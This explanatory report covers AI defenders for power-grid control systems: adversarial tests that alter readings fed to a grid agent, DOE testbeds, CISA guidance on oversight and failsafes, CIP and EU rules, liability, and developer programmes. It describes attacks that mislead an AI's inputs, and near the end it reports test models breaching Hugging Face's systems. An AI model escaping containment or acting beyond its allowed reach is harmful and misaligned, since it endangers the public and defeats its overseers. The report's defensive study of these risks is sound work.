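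Tjhay and colleagues test how faulty and deliberately altered readings affect an AI that relieves overloaded lines in a simulator called Grid2Op. Another program alters the readings the AI receives but not the simulated grid itself. The first version of this program imitates SCADA faults by randomly changing one reading at a time, sometimes to zero, for 30 minutes on average. The second alters readings at every step to make the AI's best action look worse to it. The third learns by trial and error when an alteration will do the most damage. Both deliberate versions can shift readings by up to 10 per cent, and the third can also replace a few with zero or a very large number. The researchers chose the 10 per cent limit because an earlier study had stated that state estimation could not detect changes of that size. They measure how often the AI changes its decision, how much its performance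 drops, and how long the simulated grid keeps running.

The US Department of Energy has set up two sites for testing AI at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities and suppliers can upload a model to the first, Mjölnir, and attack it to see whether it misbehaves or leaks data, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The second, Stormbreaker, is for language models and agents. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model, so they can fail to predict how a system will behave in service. Stormbreaker can also vary the instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time, or make a task progressively harder until the model fails. NLR and Cornell Tech are developing a method for stress-testing grid models together with the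 people who built them.

Knowing where a system fails is more useful against an attacker than knowing how rarely it fails. But if testers attack an AI for 40 hours and find no failures, they have shown only that they themselves could not find one in that time. The assurance case above therefore relies heavily on a separate program that permits only one isolation, a limit that holds even if an attacker can fool the AI every time.

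### The guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice on assurance for AI in OT is the guidance that CISA, Australia's ASD and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

It begins by asking whether an established technology would do the job. In an invented example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, the company sets targets, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity.

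The agencies prefer that the OT network push data out to the AI. For data sent to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and an intermediate store that staff can audit. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the grid's controls. This arrangement suits an AI that only detects attacks better than one that also responds to them, because an order to isolate a workstation has to travel back into the OT network. One solution would be a return path that accepts only a workstation's number and a time limit.

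Utilities should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and log each component's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs, distinct from any person or ordinary program, so that an investigator can tell whether an operator or the AI isolated a workstation. The guidance also recommends that utilities compare false alarms with the base rate of real events.

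If the AI's performance or safety falls below a threshold, which the agencies leave each utility to set, the utility should return to non-AI operation. For the workstation AI, the threshold might be two mistaken isolations in a month, or a decision that takes longer than five seconds. The utility would then rely on fixed detection rules and its security staff, so it has to keep both ready. An attacker could also cause mistakes to get the AI switched off, so when a threshold is crossed, the utility should look for an intruder as well as repair the AI.

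The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that operational technology (OT) requires. They are also unsure whether current methods of explaining an AI's decisions are adequate for OT. They want incident plans to cover attacks on the AI and to include ways to bypass or replace it.

### SAFERai.power and Cognito

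Two American projects are trying to turn such advice into forms and tools that a utility can use. EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power on 6 August with more than 25 founding members, including NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. The group plans to produce a risk framework, evidence templates, and an open-source assessment tool.

The central document will be an AI System Risk File, which EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes as the minimum evidence for an important use of AI. It covers the system's purpose, data, limits, human oversight, test results, monitoring and incidents, and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The file separates the supplier's evidence about the product from the utility's evidence about its own installation, because a sound product can still be unsafe with the wrong permissions or untrained staff. In the assurance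 case above, the supplier could provide evidence about detection, but the utility would have to run the drills itself.

So far SAFERai.power is mainly a plan. Version 1.0, with templates for safety and reliability cases, is due in months 13 to 18 of a two-year programme, and the full toolkit in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year and contribute about 80 hours of experts' time. Some sell products that the framework will help to judge, though EPRI says that larger payments do not buy more influence over it.

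Cognito is a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for utilities planning to use AI. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, February 2026) sets out five steps: identify a problem, choose a use of AI, check the organisation's readiness, plan the project and select safeguards. A catalogue rates each use by the consequences of failure and the maturity of the technology. A web version, still in development when the workbook was published, is now online. It calculates a risk score from 1 to 45, using nine categories of consequence, and suggests safeguards, according to the laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*.

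The catalogue rates AI that monitors OT networks for intrusions as "moderate" in consequence and ready for use, because it does not control equipment and people have time to check its alerts. That reasoning would not apply to an AI that isolates a workstation within seconds, so the utility would have to give this use a higher consequence rating. Cognito helps staff raise such questions, but it does not test the AI. For example, the workbook includes a question about what testing will validate a model update and leaves the answer to the utility.

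On its *Cognito* project page, Idaho National Laboratory offers the tool, worksheets and a video guide, but reports no results from utilities. The workbook describes one unnamed utility that used the steps to plan an AI tool for scheduling outages and won its managers' approval for a pilot. This is some evidence that Cognito helps with planning, but whether it leads to safer systems is still unknown.

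### Updates, drift and retesting

All this evidence applies only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the language model, the product's decisions may change even though its name, screens and settings stay the same. The utility then has no trials of the new model. In the simulated nuclear plant, defences that protected one model did not help another.

A supplier may turn on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, warns that such changes may never reach the utility's change-control process, even where binding standards require one. CISA advises utilities to agree with suppliers on when AI features may be switched on or off, and to keep control of the switching themselves.

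Some of the assurance evidence can remain valid after an update. The drills without a workstation and the tests of the program that limits isolations still apply if neither the network nor that program has changed. The evidence about mistakes and detection does not apply to the new version. A quick first check is to run both versions on the same 10,000 recent events. If they disagree about 12, staff can examine those 12 closely. This comparison would miss any mistake that both versions make, so staff also have to repeat the staged attacks with the new version.

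Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change after a model is trained. EPRI lists weather, grid layout and demand patterns among the causes. For example, a new solar farm might double the amount of switching at night, which the AI has learned to flag as suspicious. If the AI flags an average of four workstations a week, and the flags arrive independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, which here is 10. If conditions had not changed, the count would exceed 10 only about once in seven years, so 11 flags in a week call for an investigation into the cause, which could be drift or an intruder.

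Counting flags cannot reveal an AI that has begun to miss attacks, because a missed attack produces no flag. The utility has to replay staged attacks at regular intervals to find out. Other retests should follow particular events:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Recorded data and staged attacks, then silent running beside the old version |
| The AI gains a data source, tool or permission | A check of everything it can now reach, and the deliberate attacks on its inputs |
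| The utility rearranges its workstations or network | The drills without each workstation |
| Flags exceed the limit | A search for an intruder, then tests on recent data |
| The AI makes a serious mistake in service | All the recorded tests, with the new case added |

Some updates fix a flaw that attackers are already using, and a utility that waits for months of silent running before installing them stays exposed. It can instead install the update immediately and withdraw the AI's authority to act until the new version has passed testing, so that untested software does not make decisions. People have to make those decisions in the meantime, so the utility needs enough staff on duty.

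## Legal rules, responsibility and dependence on suppliers

A utility that has tested an AI defender also has to know whether the law lets the AI act, who has a duty to keep it from failing, and who pays if it fails. These questions fall under different bodies of law, which can assign the duty and the liability to different people.

Suppose a utility buys an AI that monitors the commands going from its control centre to its substations. The supplier recommends that the AI block all remote commands to a substation, without waiting for approval, whenever it estimates at least a 70 per cent chance of an intrusion, and the utility accepts these settings. The AI later misclassifies an engineer's switching as an attack and blocks remote commands to a 138-kilovolt substation for ten minutes. During that time a line there becomes overloaded and the operator cannot relieve it remotely. A relay disconnects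 the line, and eight thousand homes lose power for two hours.

### Authority to operate the grid

NERC's standards require companies that run the North American transmission grid to staff their real-time desks with certified operators, who must pass an exam and keep up their training. Power stations and distribution companies must follow these operators' instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful, harmful to equipment or physically impossible. European rules also require transmission operators to train and certify their control-room staff.

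No such certificate exists for software. But the standards do not require a certified person to approve every action. Protection relays and automatic load shedding legally operate without that approval, using settings that the company chose and is responsible for. Much the same applies to the AI in the example. It is allowed to isolate the substation because the utility gave it that power, and the utility remains responsible despite the supplier's recommendation.

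An AI that blocks commands may not need the advance review that remedial action schemes need. That review covers automatic devices that respond to conditions on the grid, whereas the AI responds to conditions on a computer network. A utility could therefore give the AI considerable power over substations without this safeguard.

### The CIP standards

The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are NERC's mandatory security rules for the high-voltage grid. FERC explains in a filing that they specify the results to achieve without prescribing a technology. The standards also sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact by the harm an intruder could do with them. Large control centres are high-impact, and substations at 500 kilovolts or more are medium-impact. A 138-kilovolt substation is normally low-impact and has far fewer requirements.

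A computer generally counts as part of the grid's control systems if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The standards also cover systems that control or monitor electronic access to those computers. The AI in the example meets both tests, since its actions take effect at once and it controls which commands get through. If it runs in a large control centre, it falls under stricter rules than the substation it isolated. The utility must patch it, restrict who can log in, record changes and plan for its recovery.

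These rules protect a shrinking share of the grid. NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance power is now outside the high- and medium-impact categories. Much of it belongs to small wind and solar sites or to outside companies that operate equipment remotely.

A newer standard, CIP-015, requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the networks of high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with outside connections, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. It becomes mandatory at control centres in October 2028. Utilities will have to collect network data, detect unusual activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. They may use AI for this, but the standard does not require AI or an automatic response. NERC warns that a utility without an accurate record of its equipment and normal traffic may get many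 ambiguous alerts, and may hesitate or make mistakes when it responds.

### FERC's decisions of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved three sets of changes to the CIP standards. The largest, in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), revised 11 standards to suit virtual machines, which can move between physical servers. The older standards largely assumed that each system was a particular device in a particular place.

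The order also changed the rules on exceptions. A utility whose equipment could not meet certain requirements used to need advance approval for an alternative. It will now be able to decide for itself that a system cannot comply, choose an equally effective protection and document both. FERC worried that nobody would know how often utilities did this, so it told NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report their exceptions and report the totals to FERC each year. NERC's example of a system that cannot comply is a "black box" device with few settings. A supplier might describe an AI product in similar terms, but the utility would still need an equally effective protection.

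The changes take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026. That works out to 1 July 2028, although Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April. Utilities may adopt them as early as six months after the order took effect.

A separate FERC decision, *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), covers low-impact systems such as the substation in the example. It will require utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that detection without a duty to respond leaves intruders in place. FERC declined to add such a duty, noting that utilities already need an incident response plan and that NERC intends to write guidance on response.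 Utilities can therefore still decide how quickly to respond to an attack on a small substation and whether software may do it.

The remaining decision updated the definition of a control centre, which should help utilities identify the assets that need most protection, according to FERC.

### Rules for fixed software and models that change

The current CIP rules on change control work from a baseline, a record of each system's operating system, software versions, open network ports and security patches. If the utility departs from the baseline, it must authorise the change, check that the security controls still work and update the record. This works well for software that stays the same until somebody installs a new version. An AI can change in ways that such a record may miss:

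| Change | Would the baseline show it? |
|---|---|
| The utility installs a new model file | Yes, as a new software version |
| The supplier replaces a model that runs on its own servers | Probably not, because nothing changes on the utility's computers |
| The model keeps learning from the utility's traffic | Not reliably, because the version number can stay the same |
| Someone lowers the confidence needed for isolation from 90 to 70 per cent | Not necessarily, because the baseline does not list such settings |

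The last of these could have caused the outage in the example. The revised standards allow change control that goes beyond a baseline, but FERC approved this to deal with virtual machines that move between servers. A utility that wants to control changes to a model must add its own rules, such as a contract that forbids the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

Running models on suppliers' servers also poses a problem under the CIP standards, whose drafters never considered systems deployed off site, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. Utilities with high- and medium-impact systems hardly use the cloud for control. NERC is drafting a parallel set of standards for cloud services, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as more flexible. NERC raised the project to high priority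 in January 2026 and aimed to post a first ballot that September, according to WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services*.

### May AI run inside protected control systems?

The CIP standards neither permit nor forbid AI. Some specialists want to expand them so that AI agents can work inside protected systems. One idea is to treat an agent like an employee under CIP-004, which requires a background check, training and authorisation before a person gets access.

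Tom Alrich, who writes about the CIP standards, rejects this in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*. Alrich argues that nobody can audit a language model well enough to be certain that it will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. The supplier also cannot be sure that a fault is permanently fixed, since it may return in a slightly different form. Alrich concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. Utilities could still use language models for advice. If an authorised person receives the advice and decides whether to follow it, the model has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, so on Alrich's reading no CIP requirement applies to it.

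The objection to background checks for software is sound. A background check is useful because the same person comes to work the next day, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Certainty is too strict a test, though, because neither human operators nor relays meet it. Engineers accept a relay because they can predict what it will do and limit the damage if it is wrong. An AI that could isolate only one workstation, with a separate program enforcing that limit, might meet the same standard even if nobody could explain its decisions.

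Alrich's exemption for advice also has limits. A model that reads network diagrams or configuration files may hold protected information about the grid's control systems. Mejia, in *Grid Transformation*, lists the CIP requirements that apply when a utility keeps such information in the cloud, and these requirements apply whether or not the model can act. A tool that monitors access to control systems can also fall under the standards even if it doesn't meet the 15-minute test. The exemption no longer covers a model's list of suspects once a firewall acts on it.

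The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. Such criteria would help utilities most if they were based on what the software can do to equipment, since suppliers can call almost any product advisory.

### When the EU treats a grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include, under Annex III, AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

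Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows this. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It also states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. The classification therefore depends heavily on the word "solely" and on the intended purpose given in the supplier's instructions, technical documents and advertising.

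| AI tool | Solely for cybersecurity? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Lists suspicious logins | Yes | Not a safety component |
| Blocks commands to a substation during a suspected intrusion | Probably | Probably excluded, even though a mistake can cause an outage |
| Opens a breaker to keep an intruder from damaging a transformer | Doubtful | Probably a safety component |
| Disconnects overheating equipment, whatever the cause | No | Safety component |
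| Plans routine generation | No | Probably not a safety component, if the grid needs it to function |

The tool that opens a breaker to defeat an intruder is the hardest to classify. It operates the grid's equipment and directly protects a transformer, which fits the recital's description of a safety component, although its supplier could argue that it exists only to stop cyberattacks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and under Article 3 a component qualifies as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A supplier would therefore be unwise to rely on the cybersecurity exclusion for such a tool. The classification of the AI in the example is also in doubt, but less so.

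A utility can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, for example by connecting a detector that the supplier sells only for cybersecurity to the breakers to protect equipment. Under Article 25, the utility then takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

Those duties include managing risks, keeping technical documents and logs, designing the system so that people can oversee it, and making it accurate, robust and secure. For electricity supply, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. A utility that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. If the AI in the example were high-risk, the utility would therefore be legally required to accept the recommended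 settings, and the provider would have had to show that those settings were safe.

The Act deals with models that change more directly than the CIP standards do. A provider can describe in advance how a system will keep learning, and changes within that description need no new assessment. The system must be reassessed after an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply. A system already in service on that date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a defender in 2027 may therefore never receive the evidence that the Act would require for one installed a year later, unless the utility asks for that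 evidence in the contract.

### NIS2 and the electricity network code

Other European rules still apply when a security tool is exempt from the high-risk rules. The NIS2 directive, which each EU country puts into its own law, covers most medium-sized and large electricity companies and some small ones. It requires them to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable for breaches. After a significant incident, the company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

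Under NIS2, anything that compromises data or a service provided through computer networks can count as an incident, even if there was no attacker. The company in the example might therefore have to report its own defender's mistake if the disruption was severe enough.

The EU's electricity cybersecurity network code, a regulation in force since June 2024, is narrower. It applies to organisations whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries, and it sets minimum controls for some and advanced controls for the most critical. These organisations must report certain cyberattacks within four hours of realising that an attack is reportable, but they may not know within a few hours whether they have had an attack or a false alarm. The code also calls for security requirements in purchasing, so a company it covers should have examined the AI's supplier before signing a contract.

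### Who pays for the outage

In the United States, regulators can fine a utility more than $1 million per day for each violation of a reliability standard. These fines give utilities a strong reason to prevent failures, but they do not compensate the residents of the 8,000 homes. A utility can also follow every CIP standard and still cause the outage, since none of them sets a limit on false isolations.

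Compensation for outages in the United States depends mostly on state law and contracts. Utilities' terms of service commonly limit customers' claims for outages, often to cases of gross negligence. Software contracts often limit what the supplier owes the utility, for instance to one year's fees. Suppose the two-hour outage costs households and shops $2 million and the utility $300,000, and the utility pays $150,000 a year for the AI. If both limits apply, the supplier pays at most $150,000, the utility bears at least $150,000 and customers bear the $2 million.

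Any dispute would centre on the supplier's recommended settings. The utility could argue that it followed expert advice, and the supplier could reply that only the utility knew how busy its operators were that evening. The outcome might depend on whether the supplier had disclosed how often those settings caused false alarms and whether the utility had tested them on its own network. Logs that separate the AI's actions from the operators' would show what happened, but they would not settle who should have foreseen it.

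In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects, including those that arise from later updates under their control, without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Someone hurt because a defective AI cut power to a medical device might have a claim, but a factory could not use the directive to recover lost production. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

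### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Many utilities cannot judge what they are buying, although contracts and laws assume that they can. The companies that build the most capable models are now offering to help. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. POWER, an industry magazine, describes it as a coalition of 12 technology companies that uses the model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, for 27 years.

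None of the partners that POWER names is a utility, so the grid benefits mainly through software it shares with everyone else. The benefit also depends on utilities patching the flaws that are found. This can take months or years for substation equipment, so faster discovery may at first leave them with more known flaws that they cannot yet fix.

OpenAI aims its offer directly at utilities. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, commits $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, training and technical support, with grid operators among the priority groups. OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole amount within six months. Daybreak Blue offers general models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. Suggested uses include reviewing old code, analysing suspicious activity,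 and finding and fixing flaws.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI's $1 billion commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI also reports that utilities serving more than half the US population attended a meeting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this figure reflects attendance and does not show how many utilities use the product. OpenAI gives no results from a grid operator. Its nearest example is from after attacks on American water systems, when teams used its models to check code and settings and to prepare repairs while the water kept running.

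OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted Daybreak to the industry in person, meeting executives from companies including Duke Energy, Exelon and NextEra Energy in September, according to the Politico report *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026). John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Politico that utilities cannot spend as freely on technology as large banks. Regulators may limit which technology costs utilities can recover from customers.

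### Small utilities and dependence on a few developers

The case for accepting such help is strongest where a utility has almost no security staff. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told Semafor that some small municipal utilities serving military bases have "one person working on IT", who is expected to keep out foreign governments. In an industry survey presented by Texas RE (2026), a shortage of security staff ranked 9th among the risks and attacks on AI tools ranked 18th. Respondents answered in July 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026.

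New rules add to the work of small utilities. FERC estimates that the new standard for low-impact systems will cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000, which it does not consider significant. Nearly $15,000 of this is for paperwork, which takes about 154 hours over three years, or almost four weeks of work for a utility with one IT employee. A commenter asked FERC to recommend a federal task force to develop shared security services for small utilities, but FERC ruled this outside the scope of the decision. Many of the smallest utilities only distribute power locally and are not subject to the CIP standards.

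At a small utility, an AI could read logs all night, which nobody there does now. Somebody would still have to judge its findings, install the repairs and notice its mistakes, and small utilities lack the staff for these tasks. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center combines access with training and direct help, which addresses this shortage better than credits alone would. The pilot began with public bodies and water systems. Public power utilities can also get help from a security programme that their association runs and the Department of Energy funds, according to S&P Global.

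If hundreds of utilities depend on one developer's model, an attacker who finds a way to deceive it can use the same method against all of them, and an interruption at the developer could remove their defences on the same day. This dependence may be hard to see, because OpenAI's partners are building its models into more than 35 security products and services. A utility that buys detectors from two companies, expecting them to make different mistakes, could get the same model in both, so it should ask each supplier which model the product uses. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that advanced cyber capability will soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, which would give both utilities and attackers more choice.

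Free credits can deepen a utility's dependence on a supplier. If the utility reorganises its security around them, it has to pay the normal price when they run out or go back to methods its staff have stopped practising. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's regulators have begun auditing utilities' use of AI and cited risk in utilities' "growing dependency".

AI defenders need a utility's most sensitive data to do their most useful work. A model can find a flaw in a substation's settings only if it has those settings, and a collection of such files from many utilities would be a valuable target for attackers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* tells applicants not to include vulnerabilities or confidential information in the form, but a utility that uses the service has to settle how such information is handled. The contract therefore needs to specify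 where the data go, who can read them, when the developer deletes them and whether it may train on them.

The developers have had serious security failures of their own. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, elektrik şebekelerinin güvenliği için enerji şirketleriyle görüşüyor*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in the following weeks, Mak writes. These incidents show that expert developers failed to contain their own models, which is a strong reason not to connect a model directly to grid controls just because its developer says it is safe. They do not show that the companies would leak a utility's files or that their defensive products are unsafe.

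Much of what Daybreak offers does not need such a connection. A small utility could give the model copies of old code and selected settings, have a person check the proposed repairs, and install them during planned maintenance. If the developer's service then failed or the subsidy ended, the repairs would remain and the grid would keep running. A live defender that can isolate substations makes the utility much more dependent on its supplier, because if the utility loses the defender during an attack, it has only the staff and fixed rules it has kept.
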